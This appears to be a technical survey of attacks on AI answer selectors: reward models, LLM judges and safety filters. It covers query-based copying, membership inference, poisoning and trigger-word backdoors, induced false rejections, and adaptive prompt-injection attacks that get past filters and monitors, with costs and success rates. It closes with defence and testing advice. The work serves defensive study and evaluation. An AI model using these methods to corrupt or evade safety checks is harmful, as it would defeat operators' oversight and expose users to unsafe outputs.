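The simplest case is a filter with one hidden cutoff on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker can test the midpoint, discard the half that can't contain the cutoff, and repeat. Ten queries locate the cutoff to within a thousandth, while random queries would take about a thousand. For a classifier that compares a weighted sum of d features with a cutoff, an attacker who chooses each query needs roughly d·ln(1/ε) queries to reach an error of ε, compared with d/ε random ones. With 1,000 features and a 1% error, that is about 4,600 queries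 instead of 100,000, ignoring constant factors.

In their experiments, Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied most such classifiers with about 900 queries, which cost nine cents at Amazon's prices. When the service flipped some of its answers at random, the cost rose to $3.65. All of these attacks used only the predicted label, without a score or confidence level.

These numbers don't directly apply to a modern guard model, even though it also ends in a weighted sum of features. The attacks in the theory could submit any combination of feature values, but someone attacking a guard model can submit only text, which a large network turns into features the attacker can't see. The attacker doesn't know how to write a sentence that changes one feature and leaves the others alone. Against best-of-n, they can't even write the answers. This helps explain why the UK AI Security Institute needed about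 660,000 queries to get past Anthropic's classifiers, even though each query gave it a clear decision and it was only trying to bypass them, not copy them.

The theory is therefore most useful as a warning that a selector's decisions alone can be enough to copy it when the attacker controls the input. The theory doesn't give a safe number of queries. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that theory can't yet be used to determine how hard a model is to copy under different restrictions.

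### Was this conversation in the training data?

Some attackers want to learn about the people whose data trained the selector. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The attacker must already have the text, so the attack doesn't expose new conversations, but it can still do harm. If a classifier was trained on conversations with people in distress, for example, proof that someone's conversation was among them would reveal something about that person's health.

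The basic idea is that models tend to be unusually confident about examples they have seen. Some texts are easy for any model, though, so a good attack compares the target with a similar reference classifier that never saw the text:

membership signal = ln(target's probability for the true label) − ln(reference's probability for it)

*Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by focusing on borderline texts. When a text is hard to classify, a confident and correct answer is more likely to come from memory. The attack uses an independent classifier to find such texts and measures the signal only on them.

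Against a classifier that detects users who may need emotional support, the attack identified 19% of the distress conversations that had been in the training data, with a false-positive rate of 5%. That was 3.5 times as many as standard attacks identified. The test pool contained only borderline conversations, so the 19% figure doesn't apply to the whole training set.

What the figure means for one person depends on how likely they were to be in the training data to begin with. Suppose an attacker tests 100 borderline conversations, ten of which were in the training data. The attack would pick out about two of those ten, along with four or five that were not in the data. A claim that someone's conversation was in the data would therefore usually be false if it relied on this attack, unless the attacker already had good reason to suspect it.

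Developers sometimes repeat rare examples so that a classifier learns from them properly, but this can make the leak much worse. When Hughes and colleagues included each example four times, the attack's AUC reached 0.955 in the worst case. Adding paraphrases instead of exact copies lowered the AUC and still made the classifier more accurate than it was without the extra examples.

An attacker could use the same approach on a reward model by checking whether it prefers the rater's chosen answer in a pair by a wider margin than a reference model does. Chai's engagement model learned from users' conversations, so an attack on it could reveal information about those conversations. But Hughes and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit any text and read the classifier's probabilities. A best-of-n user can do neither and sees only the selected answer, which doesn't reveal the margin. The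 risk is more serious for a reward model trained on private conversations if people can see its scores or download it.

### Does an imperfect copy help?

For a competitor, an imperfect copy is nearly as good as the original. In tests by Beigi and colleagues, the copies' scores had an average linear correlation of 0.89 with the originals' scores. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, using a copy to choose the best of several answers gains about 89% as much reward, measured by the original, as using the original to choose. Models trained on the copies won 46% to 49% of comparisons with models trained on the originals, where 50% would be a tie. The copies probably make most of their mistakes on answers of similar quality, so a competitor loses little when a copy picks the slightly worse one.

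An attacker who wants a bad answer to win needs the copy to reproduce the original's mistakes, which are rare and often involve strange text. Training the copy on a generator's normal answers provides hardly any information about how the original scores gibberish or heavy repetition. Zhao and colleagues define fidelity as how closely a copy matches its target, but average fidelity can be high even if the copy is useless on these texts.

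Even a poor copy of the selector can save the attacker many requests. Suppose one in 100 of the attacker's prompt ideas would work on the real system. Without the copy, the attacker would need 100 live tries on average to find one that works. Suppose the copy approves 80% of the ideas that work and 10% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 ideas, it would approve eight of the 10 good ones and 99 of the 990 bad ones. About one in 13 of the approved ideas would work, so the attacker would need about 13 live tries on average instead of 100.

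A copy of the selector is less useful if the attacker runs a long search for the text it scores highest. The search will find the copy's mistakes, which the original may not share, just as text that fooled one leading reward model mostly failed on others. A careful attacker would use the copy to find a few promising prompts, try them on the live system, retrain the copy on the results, and repeat. Yao and colleagues used much the same loop when they turned their copy's worst disagreements with the original into new prompts. The operator would see only the prompts tried on the live system, and those could look like an ordinary user's requests.

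## Can the selector be corrupted before release or made to reject good outputs?

An attacker who can tamper with the selector's training can plant a mistake of their choosing, without having to copy the selector or search for its existing mistakes. The preference data is the obvious place to do this. Human comparisons are expensive to collect, so many developers train reward models on public collections, and few check every pair.

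### Planting a preference

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack meant to make a language model praise or criticise a chosen name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, in answers to a wide range of questions. The researchers used another model to rewrite good answers so that they mentioned the name in the desired tone, then added pairs that marked these answers as better than ordinary poor ones. They added other pairs to train the reward model to give low scores to mentions in the opposite tone. In total, they added 3,500 pairs to one public collection (1% of its size) and 2,000 pairs to a smaller one (4.6%).

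The poisoned reward models preferred the planted answers to the ones people had originally chosen 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the collection and the tone. Reward models trained on clean data did so 22% of the time on the smaller collection and 65% on the larger one, so the poisoning had a much larger effect on the smaller collection. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%, so a normal benchmark would not have revealed the poisoning.

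An attacker can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an attack in which a dishonest annotator adds a secret word to some harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. Poisoning 0.5% of the answer pairs (212 pairs) cut a reward model's accuracy on prompts with the secret word from 73% to 42%, and poisoning 5% cut it to 28%. Accuracy on prompts without the word didn't fall.

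At 50% accuracy, the reward model would favour neither safe nor harmful answers. The smaller dose therefore roughly eliminates its preference for safe answers, and the larger dose reverses it.

### A live selector needs less poison

Rando and Tramèr then used the poisoned reward models to train language models, and most of the damage did not carry over. The backdoor reached the language model only when they poisoned about 5% of the pairs, or 3% if they trained for twice as long or attacked a single topic. One likely reason is that the attacker can't choose what the language model writes during training, so the reward model can only reinforce harmful answers that happen to appear.

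When the reward model selects live outputs, the poison takes effect immediately. Suppose a generator writes a harmful answer to some prompt 2% of the time, and the system picks from 64 candidates. If the scores of safe and harmful answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, the measured accuracies imply these results for a prompt with the secret word:

| Share of pairs poisoned | Reward model's accuracy | Chance that the user receives a harmful answer |
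|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 42% | about 4% |
| 5% | 28% | about 10% |

So a dose far too small to affect the trained language model could make harmful answers about 20 times as common in a system that uses the reward model as a selector. The reason for this difference holds whatever we assume about the scores, although the exact figures depend on that assumption.

Two studies also found that poisoned data changes a model's preferences more easily than its outputs. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained language models directly on preference pairs, 10% of them poisoned. The models assigned the attacker's answer a higher probability in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but wrote such answers to new prompts much less reliably. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned 5% of a reward model's pairs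 and found almost no effect on the language model trained with it. When they had also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in an earlier stage of the language model's training, the attack largely succeeded, except on the smallest model.

A developer could train a chatbot with a poisoned reward model, test the chatbot, find nothing wrong, and then use the same reward model as a live selector, where the backdoor works.

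Training doesn't always weaken the poison, though. Baumgärtner and colleagues repeatedly had a poisoned reward model pick the best of 32 answers, then trained the generator on the chosen answers. In most of their experiments, one round was enough to double the frequency of the planted mentions. When the researchers had poisoned the smaller collection with praise, all six names appeared favourably in at least 95% of answers after three rounds, but criticism was harder to plant.

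Those generators had also trained on the planted answers. The researchers estimate that an attacker who can poison only the reward model needs a generator that already produces the desired mention in more than about 5% of samples. This is consistent with the fact that a selector can only choose from the outputs it is given. If the generator produces the mention in 5.3% of samples, a pool of 32 contains at least one mention 82% of the time, but at 0.1% it does so only 3% of the time.

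They also gave the poisoned generators' answers to a clean reward model, which picked few answers with planted mentions until most of the candidates contained one. A selector can therefore limit the effect of a partly poisoned generator, provided that the attacker hasn't corrupted the selector too.

### Backdoored judges and downloaded models

LLM judges can carry backdoors too. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a judge to score answers from 1 to 5 and poisoned 10% of its training examples so that a rare word in an answer would earn a high score. The paper compared attackers with different amounts of control over the data.

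| What the attacker controls | Average mark before | Average mark after | Answers given top marks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text of some examples | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1% |
| The text and the marks | 1.4 | 3.0 | 25% |
| The text, the marks and which examples to change | 1.5 | 4.9 | 94% |

An unpoisoned GPT-4o-mini judge gave the same answers an average of about 1.6. An attacker with full control who poisoned only 1% of the examples still raised the average mark from 1.4 to 4.6. But someone who can only post text on the web and hope that a developer collects it has much less power than one would infer from these figures.

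The same method worked on other components that act directly on live traffic. A small Llama Guard model passed 45% of unsafe prompts containing the trigger before poisoning and 83% after, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 93%. A poisoned model that ranks documents for a search system put the attacker's document first 97% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a clean version.

A backdoor trigger that has to appear in the answer is of little use to an attacker in best-of-n if most of the candidates contain it. Rando and Tramèr planted a more dangerous backdoor whose trigger goes in the prompt, so a user only has to type it to reverse the ranking of safe and harmful answers.

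An operator who downloads a reward model may be installing such a backdoor without knowing it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) warns that attackers could distribute poisoned models through public repositories. The supplier of a model controls all of its training, so the strongest row in the table applies. High leaderboard accuracy is little reassurance, because these attacks barely change ordinary accuracy.

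Inspecting the data doesn't always help either. *GREAT* (2025) uses natural angry wording as the trigger and aims for a backdoor that also responds to angry phrases absent from the training data, so inspectors can't search for a single odd word. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) attacks reward models for image generators without changing any preference labels. The attacker supplies images that look harmless to annotators, but the reward model's image encoder represents them much like a different concept that the attacker is targeting. The annotators label the images honestly, and those labels train the reward model incorrectly.

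Tong and colleagues had more success with model merging, which averages the weights of two models built from the same base. They merged two poisoned judges, one that gives marks and one that compares answers. This cut the rate of top marks from 94% to zero and raised accuracy on ordinary answers from 45% to 54%. The repair is promising and takes little compute, but they tested it on only 80 prompts and against an attacker who hadn't planned for merging.

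The method in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* instead finds internal features that become unusually active on manipulated inputs and suppresses them. It needs matched examples with and without the manipulation, so someone who has just downloaded a model would first have to find its trigger.

### When users' ratings retrain the selector

Some operators keep retraining on feedback from the public, as Chai did when it trained its reward model on how users reacted to replies. Any user can then contribute poisoned data without breaking into the operator's systems.

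*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what an ordinary user could achieve with only prompts and votes. The user can't write the model's answers, but can prompt it to state a chosen falsehood about half the time, then upvote the falsehood. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, a tenth of them poisoned. In multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model then chose the false answer 65% of the time, up from 5%.

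Large amounts of honest feedback didn't weaken the attack much. With false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the total. However, the ordinary ratings came from a general collection and weren't about the false claims. On a popular topic, other users would probably downvote the false claims, so the attack might need many more poisoned ratings.

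The attack was weaker when the model had to write its own answer. The model produced insecure code in 60% of tests, but on invented facts and financial news it mostly went back to its old answers. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, it made the false claim only 16% of the time.

Hillel and colleagues retrained the generator, so none of these rates applies directly to a selector. The multiple-choice results are probably the better guide, because they measure which of two given answers the model favours, and a selector only chooses between given answers.

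Selection can also keep honest users from correcting the selector's mistakes, since they rate only the answers they see. An answer that the selector wrongly scores low rarely reaches them, so it gets few of the good ratings that could raise its score. A planted preference puts the attacker's favoured answers in front of more users, who can downvote the bad ones only if they recognise them as bad.

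*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) warns that attackers could corrupt reward models that learn from public feedback, making them favour particular political or demographic groups. It proposes calculating a guaranteed limit on the damage from an attacker who adapts during training. The paper's reward model is a weighted sum of features from an older language model, so the guarantee doesn't yet cover the large networks that live systems use.

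### Making a filter reject harmless text

Some attackers may only want the system to stop working. They can try to make its filter reject harmless text, which causes a denial of service.

Making the selector reject good outputs is easier in one respect than making it choose a bad one, because the attacker doesn't have to favour one candidate over another. If a threshold filter reads the prompt along with each answer, one piece of text in the prompt could push every candidate's score below the cutoff.

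Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, searched for short strings that make a safeguard reject any request they are added to. They tested the strings on safe requests, including general questions, maths and programming.

| Attacker's access | Safeguard | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Llama Guard 3 | 97% |
| Decisions only | Llama Guard 3 | 85% |
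| Decisions only | GPT-3.5 | 53% |
| Decisions only | GPT-4o | 16% |
| String built on Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 2 | 66% |
| String built on Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o | 0.7% |

The first string was about 30 characters long and contained only English words. Some of the strings contained violent words, which might have given a guard model some reason to flag them. But when the researchers banned a list of toxic words from the strings, slightly longer ones still caused the guard model to block 98% of safe requests.

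The decision-only attack on Llama Guard 3 probably looks stronger than it should, because it drew its replacement words from a list that the researchers made with access to model weights. The GPT models in the table refused requests themselves, without a separate filter, so those results are weaker evidence about guard models.

Llama Guard had also become more vulnerable with each version. Zhang and colleagues think its developers paid too little attention to induced false alarms. Two existing defences reduced the attack's success, but they left the guard catching fewer than 30% of unsafe requests.

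To harm other people, the attacker has to get the string into their requests. The researchers suggest that an attacker could do this through compromised software or a malicious prompt template that people copy from the web. A web page could also carry the string if the filter reads retrieved material, though they didn't test this. The guards they tested checked requests, so rejection rates may differ for a filter that checks finished answers.

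A corrupted selector can reject good outputs without any special text from the user. Tong and colleagues arranged for a competitor's answers to contain a trigger and trained judges to give those answers the lowest mark. With control over the text and marks, they got the judges to do so 95% to 98% of the time, though the rate was 64% to 76% even before the attack.

### When the system keeps trying

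An attack that makes the selector reject good outputs also costs the operator money if the system samples again after each rejection. When each sample passes independently with probability p, the system needs 1/p samples on average for each accepted output. Lowering the pass rate from 90% to 10% raises that average from about 1.1 samples to 10, so each answer costs nine times as much to generate.

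| | 90% pass | 10% pass |
|---|---|---|
| Average samples per accepted output | 1.1 | 10 |
| Samples needed for a 95% chance of at least one accepted output | 2 | 29 |
| Chance that five samples all fail | 0.001% | 59% |
| Average number of accepted candidates in a pool of 16 | 14.4 | 1.6 |

If each sample takes five seconds and the system draws them one at a time, the average wait also rises, from under six seconds to 50.

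These averages are optimistic because an attack rarely affects all requests equally. Suppose half the requests have a pass rate of 19% and the other half 1%. The overall pass rate is still 10%, but the average number of samples is about 53 because the harder requests take 100 each on average. If an attack blocks every possible answer to some request, a system with no limit on samples never stops generating them.

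Limiting retries reduces computation but causes more refusals. With a limit of five samples, a system with a 10% pass rate fails to answer 59% of requests. At the same pass rate, a filter-then-rank system that always generates 16 samples has at least one accepted candidate 81% of the time. It usually has only one or two, so the reward model has almost nothing to choose from despite the extra sampling.

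Attackers can also increase the compute each sample takes. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes poisoned fine-tuning that makes a model write much longer answers or traps an agent in an endless loop. If an attack makes each answer five times as long and cuts the pass rate from 90% to 10%, the operator generates about 45 times as much text per accepted answer.

Retries are especially expensive for coding agents because each one can involve many commands and model calls. Someone who can add text to a project's files could use the public OpenHands critic to search privately for wording that lowers the score of good work and triggers needless retries. The product's limit of three retries limits the cost, but each needless retry also gives the agent another chance to break working code.

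## Which defences help, and how should they be tested?

Operators can keep the selector private, which OpenHands does not do, to stop attackers from testing attacks on it beforehand. They can also hide its scores and the rejected candidates. This is usually the easiest defence. The main drawback is that honest users no longer get a warning when the system has little confidence in its answer.

### Keeping scores and losing candidates secret

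Hiding the scores hinders any attack that improves a text in small steps, including the searches that produced high-scoring gibberish. Hiding the rejected outputs reduces what an attacker learns from each choice. Neither measure stops an attacker who can work from decisions alone. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that its decision-only attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers cost about $330 and $210 respectively, so the expense would deter few attackers.

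A system can also help an attacker by revealing which component blocked a request. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) attacked a pipeline that placed a chat model between an input filter and an output filter. A standard jailbreak that rewrites requests persuasively failed on every request in a set of clearly harmful ones. They then attacked the components one at a time, assuming that the attacker could tell which one had blocked a request. Their best attack succeeded on 71% of the requests. When they developed the attack on a similar pipeline and transferred it to this one, it succeeded on 33%.

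The difference between 71% and 33% only roughly measures how much secrecy helps, because the two attacks used different methods. The researchers also chose which texts to transfer by testing them on the target's separate components, which an outsider couldn't do.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look the same, whichever component produced them. They also recommend running every stage even after an early rejection, so that the response time doesn't reveal which stage rejected the request. In a filter-then-rank system, this could mean generating and scoring a full pool of candidates for a request that has already been rejected. To make attacks less likely to transfer, they suggest training the filters on private data and not releasing closely related models. The transferred attack sent the target at most 40 requests per harmful question, so the operator would have had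 little chance to notice it.

Hiding a model's probabilities is a weaker defence against copying than one might expect. In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a standard collection of small photographs to test attacks that copy image classifiers. A copy trained on the classifier's probabilities reached 87% accuracy, and a copy made by a different attack, which used only the chosen labels, reached 85%.

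One defence replaces the classifier with three differently built models and averages their outputs. Each model learns to answer ordinary queries correctly while making its answers hard to imitate.

| What the attacker sees | Copy's accuracy, no defence | With random noise in the probabilities | With the three-model defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 87% | 84% | 41% |
| Labels only | 85% | 84% | 71% |

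The defence didn't reduce accuracy for honest users, though the operator has to train and run three models. It was much less effective against the attacker who saw only labels. A best-of-n user is in a similar position, since they see which output was chosen but not the scores. The attackers in the study could submit any image and sent 8 million to 20 million queries, so the copying rates don't apply to a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

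### Making the selector unpredictable

An operator can add randomness by using soft best-of-n or by picking one of several reward models at random for each request. With three reward models, an attacker's text that fools only one of them works on a third of requests. An attacker who can try five times still has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Randomness does more to slow an attacker's search for a better prompt. If a new wording raises a prompt's success rate from 30% to 40%, the attacker needs roughly 350 tries of each wording to detect the improvement reliably. However, best-of-n already has much of this protection because the generator writes new candidates for every request, so extra randomness in the selector adds less.

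A filter with a fixed threshold can gain more from randomness, because without it the same text always gets the same decision. But randomness also gives attackers another chance each time they resend a blocked text, which is how repeated requests got past SAGE. Randomness therefore suits a filter only if the operator also limits repeated attempts.

Choosing an answer at random in proportion to the scores can also make answers worse. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) combined the scores of four language models to choose among answers to school maths problems. Always taking the answer with the highest weighted score generally did better than choosing at random in this way, although with the strongest generator all the methods were within a few percentage points of each other.

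### Why several scorers can fail together

Suppose two filters each miss 5% of unsafe answers, and an answer has to pass both. If their errors are independent, an unsafe answer gets past both 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, the second filter adds nothing and the miss rate stays at 5%. In between, with m as each filter's miss rate and ρ as the correlation between their errors:

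P(both miss) = m² + ρ·m·(1 − m)

| Correlation between the errors | Unsafe answers that pass both filters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.21 | 1.2% |
| 0.56 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 5% |

The two middle values come from real models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often LLM judges made the same mistakes when choosing the better of two answers. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21. They provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, by the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation.

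More accurate judges made more correlated errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A majority vote among them was right 93.3% of the time, so an operator who paid for all three would have gained very little accuracy. Three independent judges of the same accuracy would have reached about 98%.

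Strong and weak judges made largely different mistakes, so mixing them reduced the overlap. But the mixed group's majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time, because the weak judges made many more mistakes.

Models also share errors on tasks other than judging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong answers. Using a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, the commercial decision model. Similar training data probably explains part of this, but neither study of judges could isolate the cause.

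Combining reward models helps against accidental errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared single reward models with groups of five at choosing the best of several summaries, and measured how often the chosen summary beat an ordinary one. The summary chosen by a single model won 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% with five models that shared their original language training and differed only in the random seed for preference training, and 90% with five that differed from the start of language training.

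A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these results, so the percentages may make them look better than they are. However, a separate language model also preferred the summaries chosen by the more diverse group. Even that group kept the biases its members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues used such a group to train a chatbot, about half of its answers were lists, compared with 8% of those in the preference data.

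Using diverse reward models also takes more compute, because running five separate models takes about five times as much as running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less compute, in which the reward models share most of one network and differ only in small added parts, but these models probably also share more of their errors.

If the operator averages the reward models' scores, one model's enormous error can outweigh several correct low scores. Taking the lowest score is safer against a text that fools only one model, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that it generally chose worse answers than averaging did. Taking the lowest score also requires the models to share a common scale, which training on comparisons alone doesn't provide, so they added a training penalty that kept the scores for each pair of answers centred near zero.

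Running one checking model several times takes fewer resources. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol had six copies of a language model vote on each answer, with some randomness in each vote. If too few copies approved, the system wrote a new answer.

In one test, a user insisted on a wrong solution to a maths problem. Checking cut wrong final answers from 62% to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of a single unchecked answer. The other test used a prompt designed to make a customer service bot reveal a password. Checking cut leaks from 22% to 3.2%, and only one of the 137 rejected answers was acceptable.

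Identical checkers are prone to the same mistakes, so reducing failures further takes more computing. If all bad answers were equally likely to be approved, each tenfold cut in failures would take roughly as much extra computing as writing four more answers. When the researchers allowed for some bad answers fooling the checkers more often than others, the figure rose to about 10 answers in one test and 13 in the other. They prove that adding checkers can make failures as rare as the operator likes, but only if some safe answer has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one. An attacker who finds an unsafe answer that nearly every checker approves breaks that condition. The tests used fixed prompts that didn't adapt to the checkers.

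An informed attacker would search for text that fools the whole group of judges, though fooling some of them might be enough. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a few judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. Low correlation on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that a group will resist attack.

### Giving a separate filter the power to refuse

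A system that averages more scorers still has to return an answer, even if every candidate is unsafe. A separate safety filter can reject all the candidates, however high their rewards, so an attacker who corrupts only the reward model can't get an answer through if the filter recognises it as unsafe. The operator must let the system refuse when no candidate passes, and should avoid loosening the filter just to get an answer.

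The filter also needs to be different from the reward model. Llama Guard 3 and the leading Skywork reward model were both built from the same Llama model, so they may make some of the same errors. A general model can be a better filter than one built for safety. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, a general Gemma 2 model with a few examples in its prompt stopped more attacks than ShieldGemma, a safety model developed from the same base.

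They compared the filters at settings that refused 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high for most applications. Even at these strict settings, the pipeline failed against their staged attack. Operators should therefore compare filters at a false-rejection rate their users would tolerate.

Hiding the user's message from the output filter keeps a jailbreak in the prompt from reaching the filter directly. But Anthropic found that a filter without the prompt can miss answers whose meaning depends on it. The generator can also carry text from the prompt into its answer, where the filter reads it, as happened in the staged attack.

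*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested four filters that look for instructions planted in text. An automated search for attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters and 71% against the fourth. The search used the filters' confidence scores, which a careful operator would hide, but people in an online contest also produced hundreds of successful attacks. Many of the successful texts looked harmless out of context, so a stricter filter would also have blocked many honest ones. Stacking several filters didn't solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence, because they stop unsophisticated attackers and are easy to add.

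### Cleaning and marking untrusted text

Before a selector scores an answer, the operator can strip hidden characters, limit the answer's length, and separate third-party text from the user's request. These steps take little compute and stop some crude attacks, such as the very long gibberish that fooled reward models.

Marking text as untrusted works poorly against an attacker who expects it. Nasr and colleagues tested two such defences for AI agents. Spotlighting uses special markers to distinguish trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. One effective attack presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task, so reminding the model of that task didn't help.

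These tests measured whether an agent obeyed planted instructions, so their results apply most directly to selectors that use an LLM judge. A conventional reward model doesn't follow instructions, and there is little reason to expect markers to change its scores correctly unless it was trained on examples that contain them.

Removing a web page from the scorer's input is more reliable than marking it, because the page can then influence the score only through the candidates. However, the scorer can no longer check whether an answer represents the page accurately. An operator could give the page to a separate fact-checking model but not to the reward model, so planted text would have to manipulate both models in different ways.

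Changes to the input can also harm ordinary scoring, as they did with the Tulu 3 reward model, so the operator has to remeasure selection quality after adding any cleaning step.

### Watching for patterns across accounts

Attacks that learn from decisions usually need many similar requests, which an operator can look for. UK AISI recommends monitoring traffic in batches, because single requests don't reveal the pattern. Monitoring is also one of the few defences against copying that doesn't degrade the answers honest users get.

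*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes two ways to detect adversarial attacks from patterns in queries. One converts each query into a compact form and looks for near-duplicates. The other flags accounts that send many queries close to the classifier's decision boundary, where the two most likely labels have almost equal probabilities. The paper also reports that a modified version of a known attack evaded Blacklight, an existing detector that compares short fragments of queries.

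In best-of-n, the equivalent of a boundary query is a near-tie between the top candidates, which the operator can log even if users never see the scores. But near-ties can be common in honest use, as they were among the coding agents, so using them alone to flag attackers would also flag many ordinary users.

An informed attacker would spread the requests across many accounts. A 660,000-query attack divided among 1,000 accounts is only 660 requests per account, so the operator has to compare requests across accounts to detect the attack. That means storing more of what users write for longer, which reduces their privacy. Monitoring can also flag many honest users. With a million honest accounts, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means 1,000 accounts are wrongly flagged. And monitoring can't detect a search that the attacker runs on a private copy or a similar public model.

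### Defences that failed against informed attackers

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but when Nasr and colleagues chose a method suited to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. None of the 12 was a reward model choosing among answers, but the same method of testing applies directly to reward models.

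| Defence | Success of standard attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore planted instructions | 2% | 96% |
| The two-filter pipeline tested by McKenzie and colleagues | 0% | 71% |

The attacker in a test should know how the defence works. MELON, for instance, runs an agent a second time with a different, hidden request and checks whether it takes the same actions. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details of it. An operator can keep passwords and random seeds from the tester, but the design will probably leak or be guessed.

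An operator who tests only with automated attacks will miss attacks that people can find. On a selection of the defences and tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers collectively succeeded every time. The human result came from a contest with more than 500 participants, so it doesn't show how well one typical attacker would do.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the resources an attack requires, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all. An operator also needs to know how many it requires. A defence that raises the number of queries needed from 1,000 to a million may still be worth having, particularly if monitoring would catch most people who send that many. The operator should therefore report how the attack success rate grows with the number of queries, rather than a single rate.

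The grading needs care as well. Nasr and colleagues checked successful attacks by hand, because an attack can fool the classifier that marks the results. Using several LLM judges can also mislead a tester who counts every vote as separate evidence. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, counting votes this way produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each pair of answers once.

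### What to measure before release

Testing the filter or the reward model alone can't show how the two will behave together, as Wachi and colleagues found when they swapped reward models behind the same filter. The operator has to test the complete system with the number of candidates it will use in deployment.

The operator should then compare the selected answer with a random allowed candidate from the same pool. If both are unsafe equally often, the problem lies mainly in the generator or the filter. If the selected answer is unsafe more often, the reward model is making the output less safe, and the operator might do better to ignore its scores.

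Wachi and colleagues also provide a check that uses the scores. For one prompt, choose any score s. Let A be the average number of safe candidates in the pool that pass the filter and score above s, and let B be the same number for unsafe candidates. Then:

P(the system returns an unsafe answer) ≤ B + e^(−A)

If a pool contains an average of five such safe candidates and 0.01 unsafe ones, the limit is about 1.7%. The formula assumes independent candidates, so it doesn't cover agents that revise their earlier work. An attacker's prompt can change A and B, so the operator should estimate them on attack prompts as well as ordinary ones.

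Before release, the operator needs at least these measurements:

- **Unsafe answers:** the rate for the complete system, for a random allowed candidate and for a single sample. Zero failures in 300 independent tests still allows a true rate of about 1%, so showing that a rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.
- **Shared misses:** how often every filter or scorer accepts the same bad answer, measured on ordinary answers and on text built to fool the whole group.
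- **Costs to honest users:** false rejections, requests that get no answer, extra delay, and any loss of answer quality compared with the undefended system.
- **Resistance to attack:** success after 1, 100, 10,000 and more queries, reported separately for attackers who see only decisions, who see scores, and who have a copy of the selector or a similar model.
- **Detection:** how many queries an attacker can send before monitoring flags them, with one account and with many, and how many honest accounts the same rule flags.

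The operator should repeat the measurements after changing the generator, the selector or the number of candidates, because any of these changes can affect which answers the selector picks.
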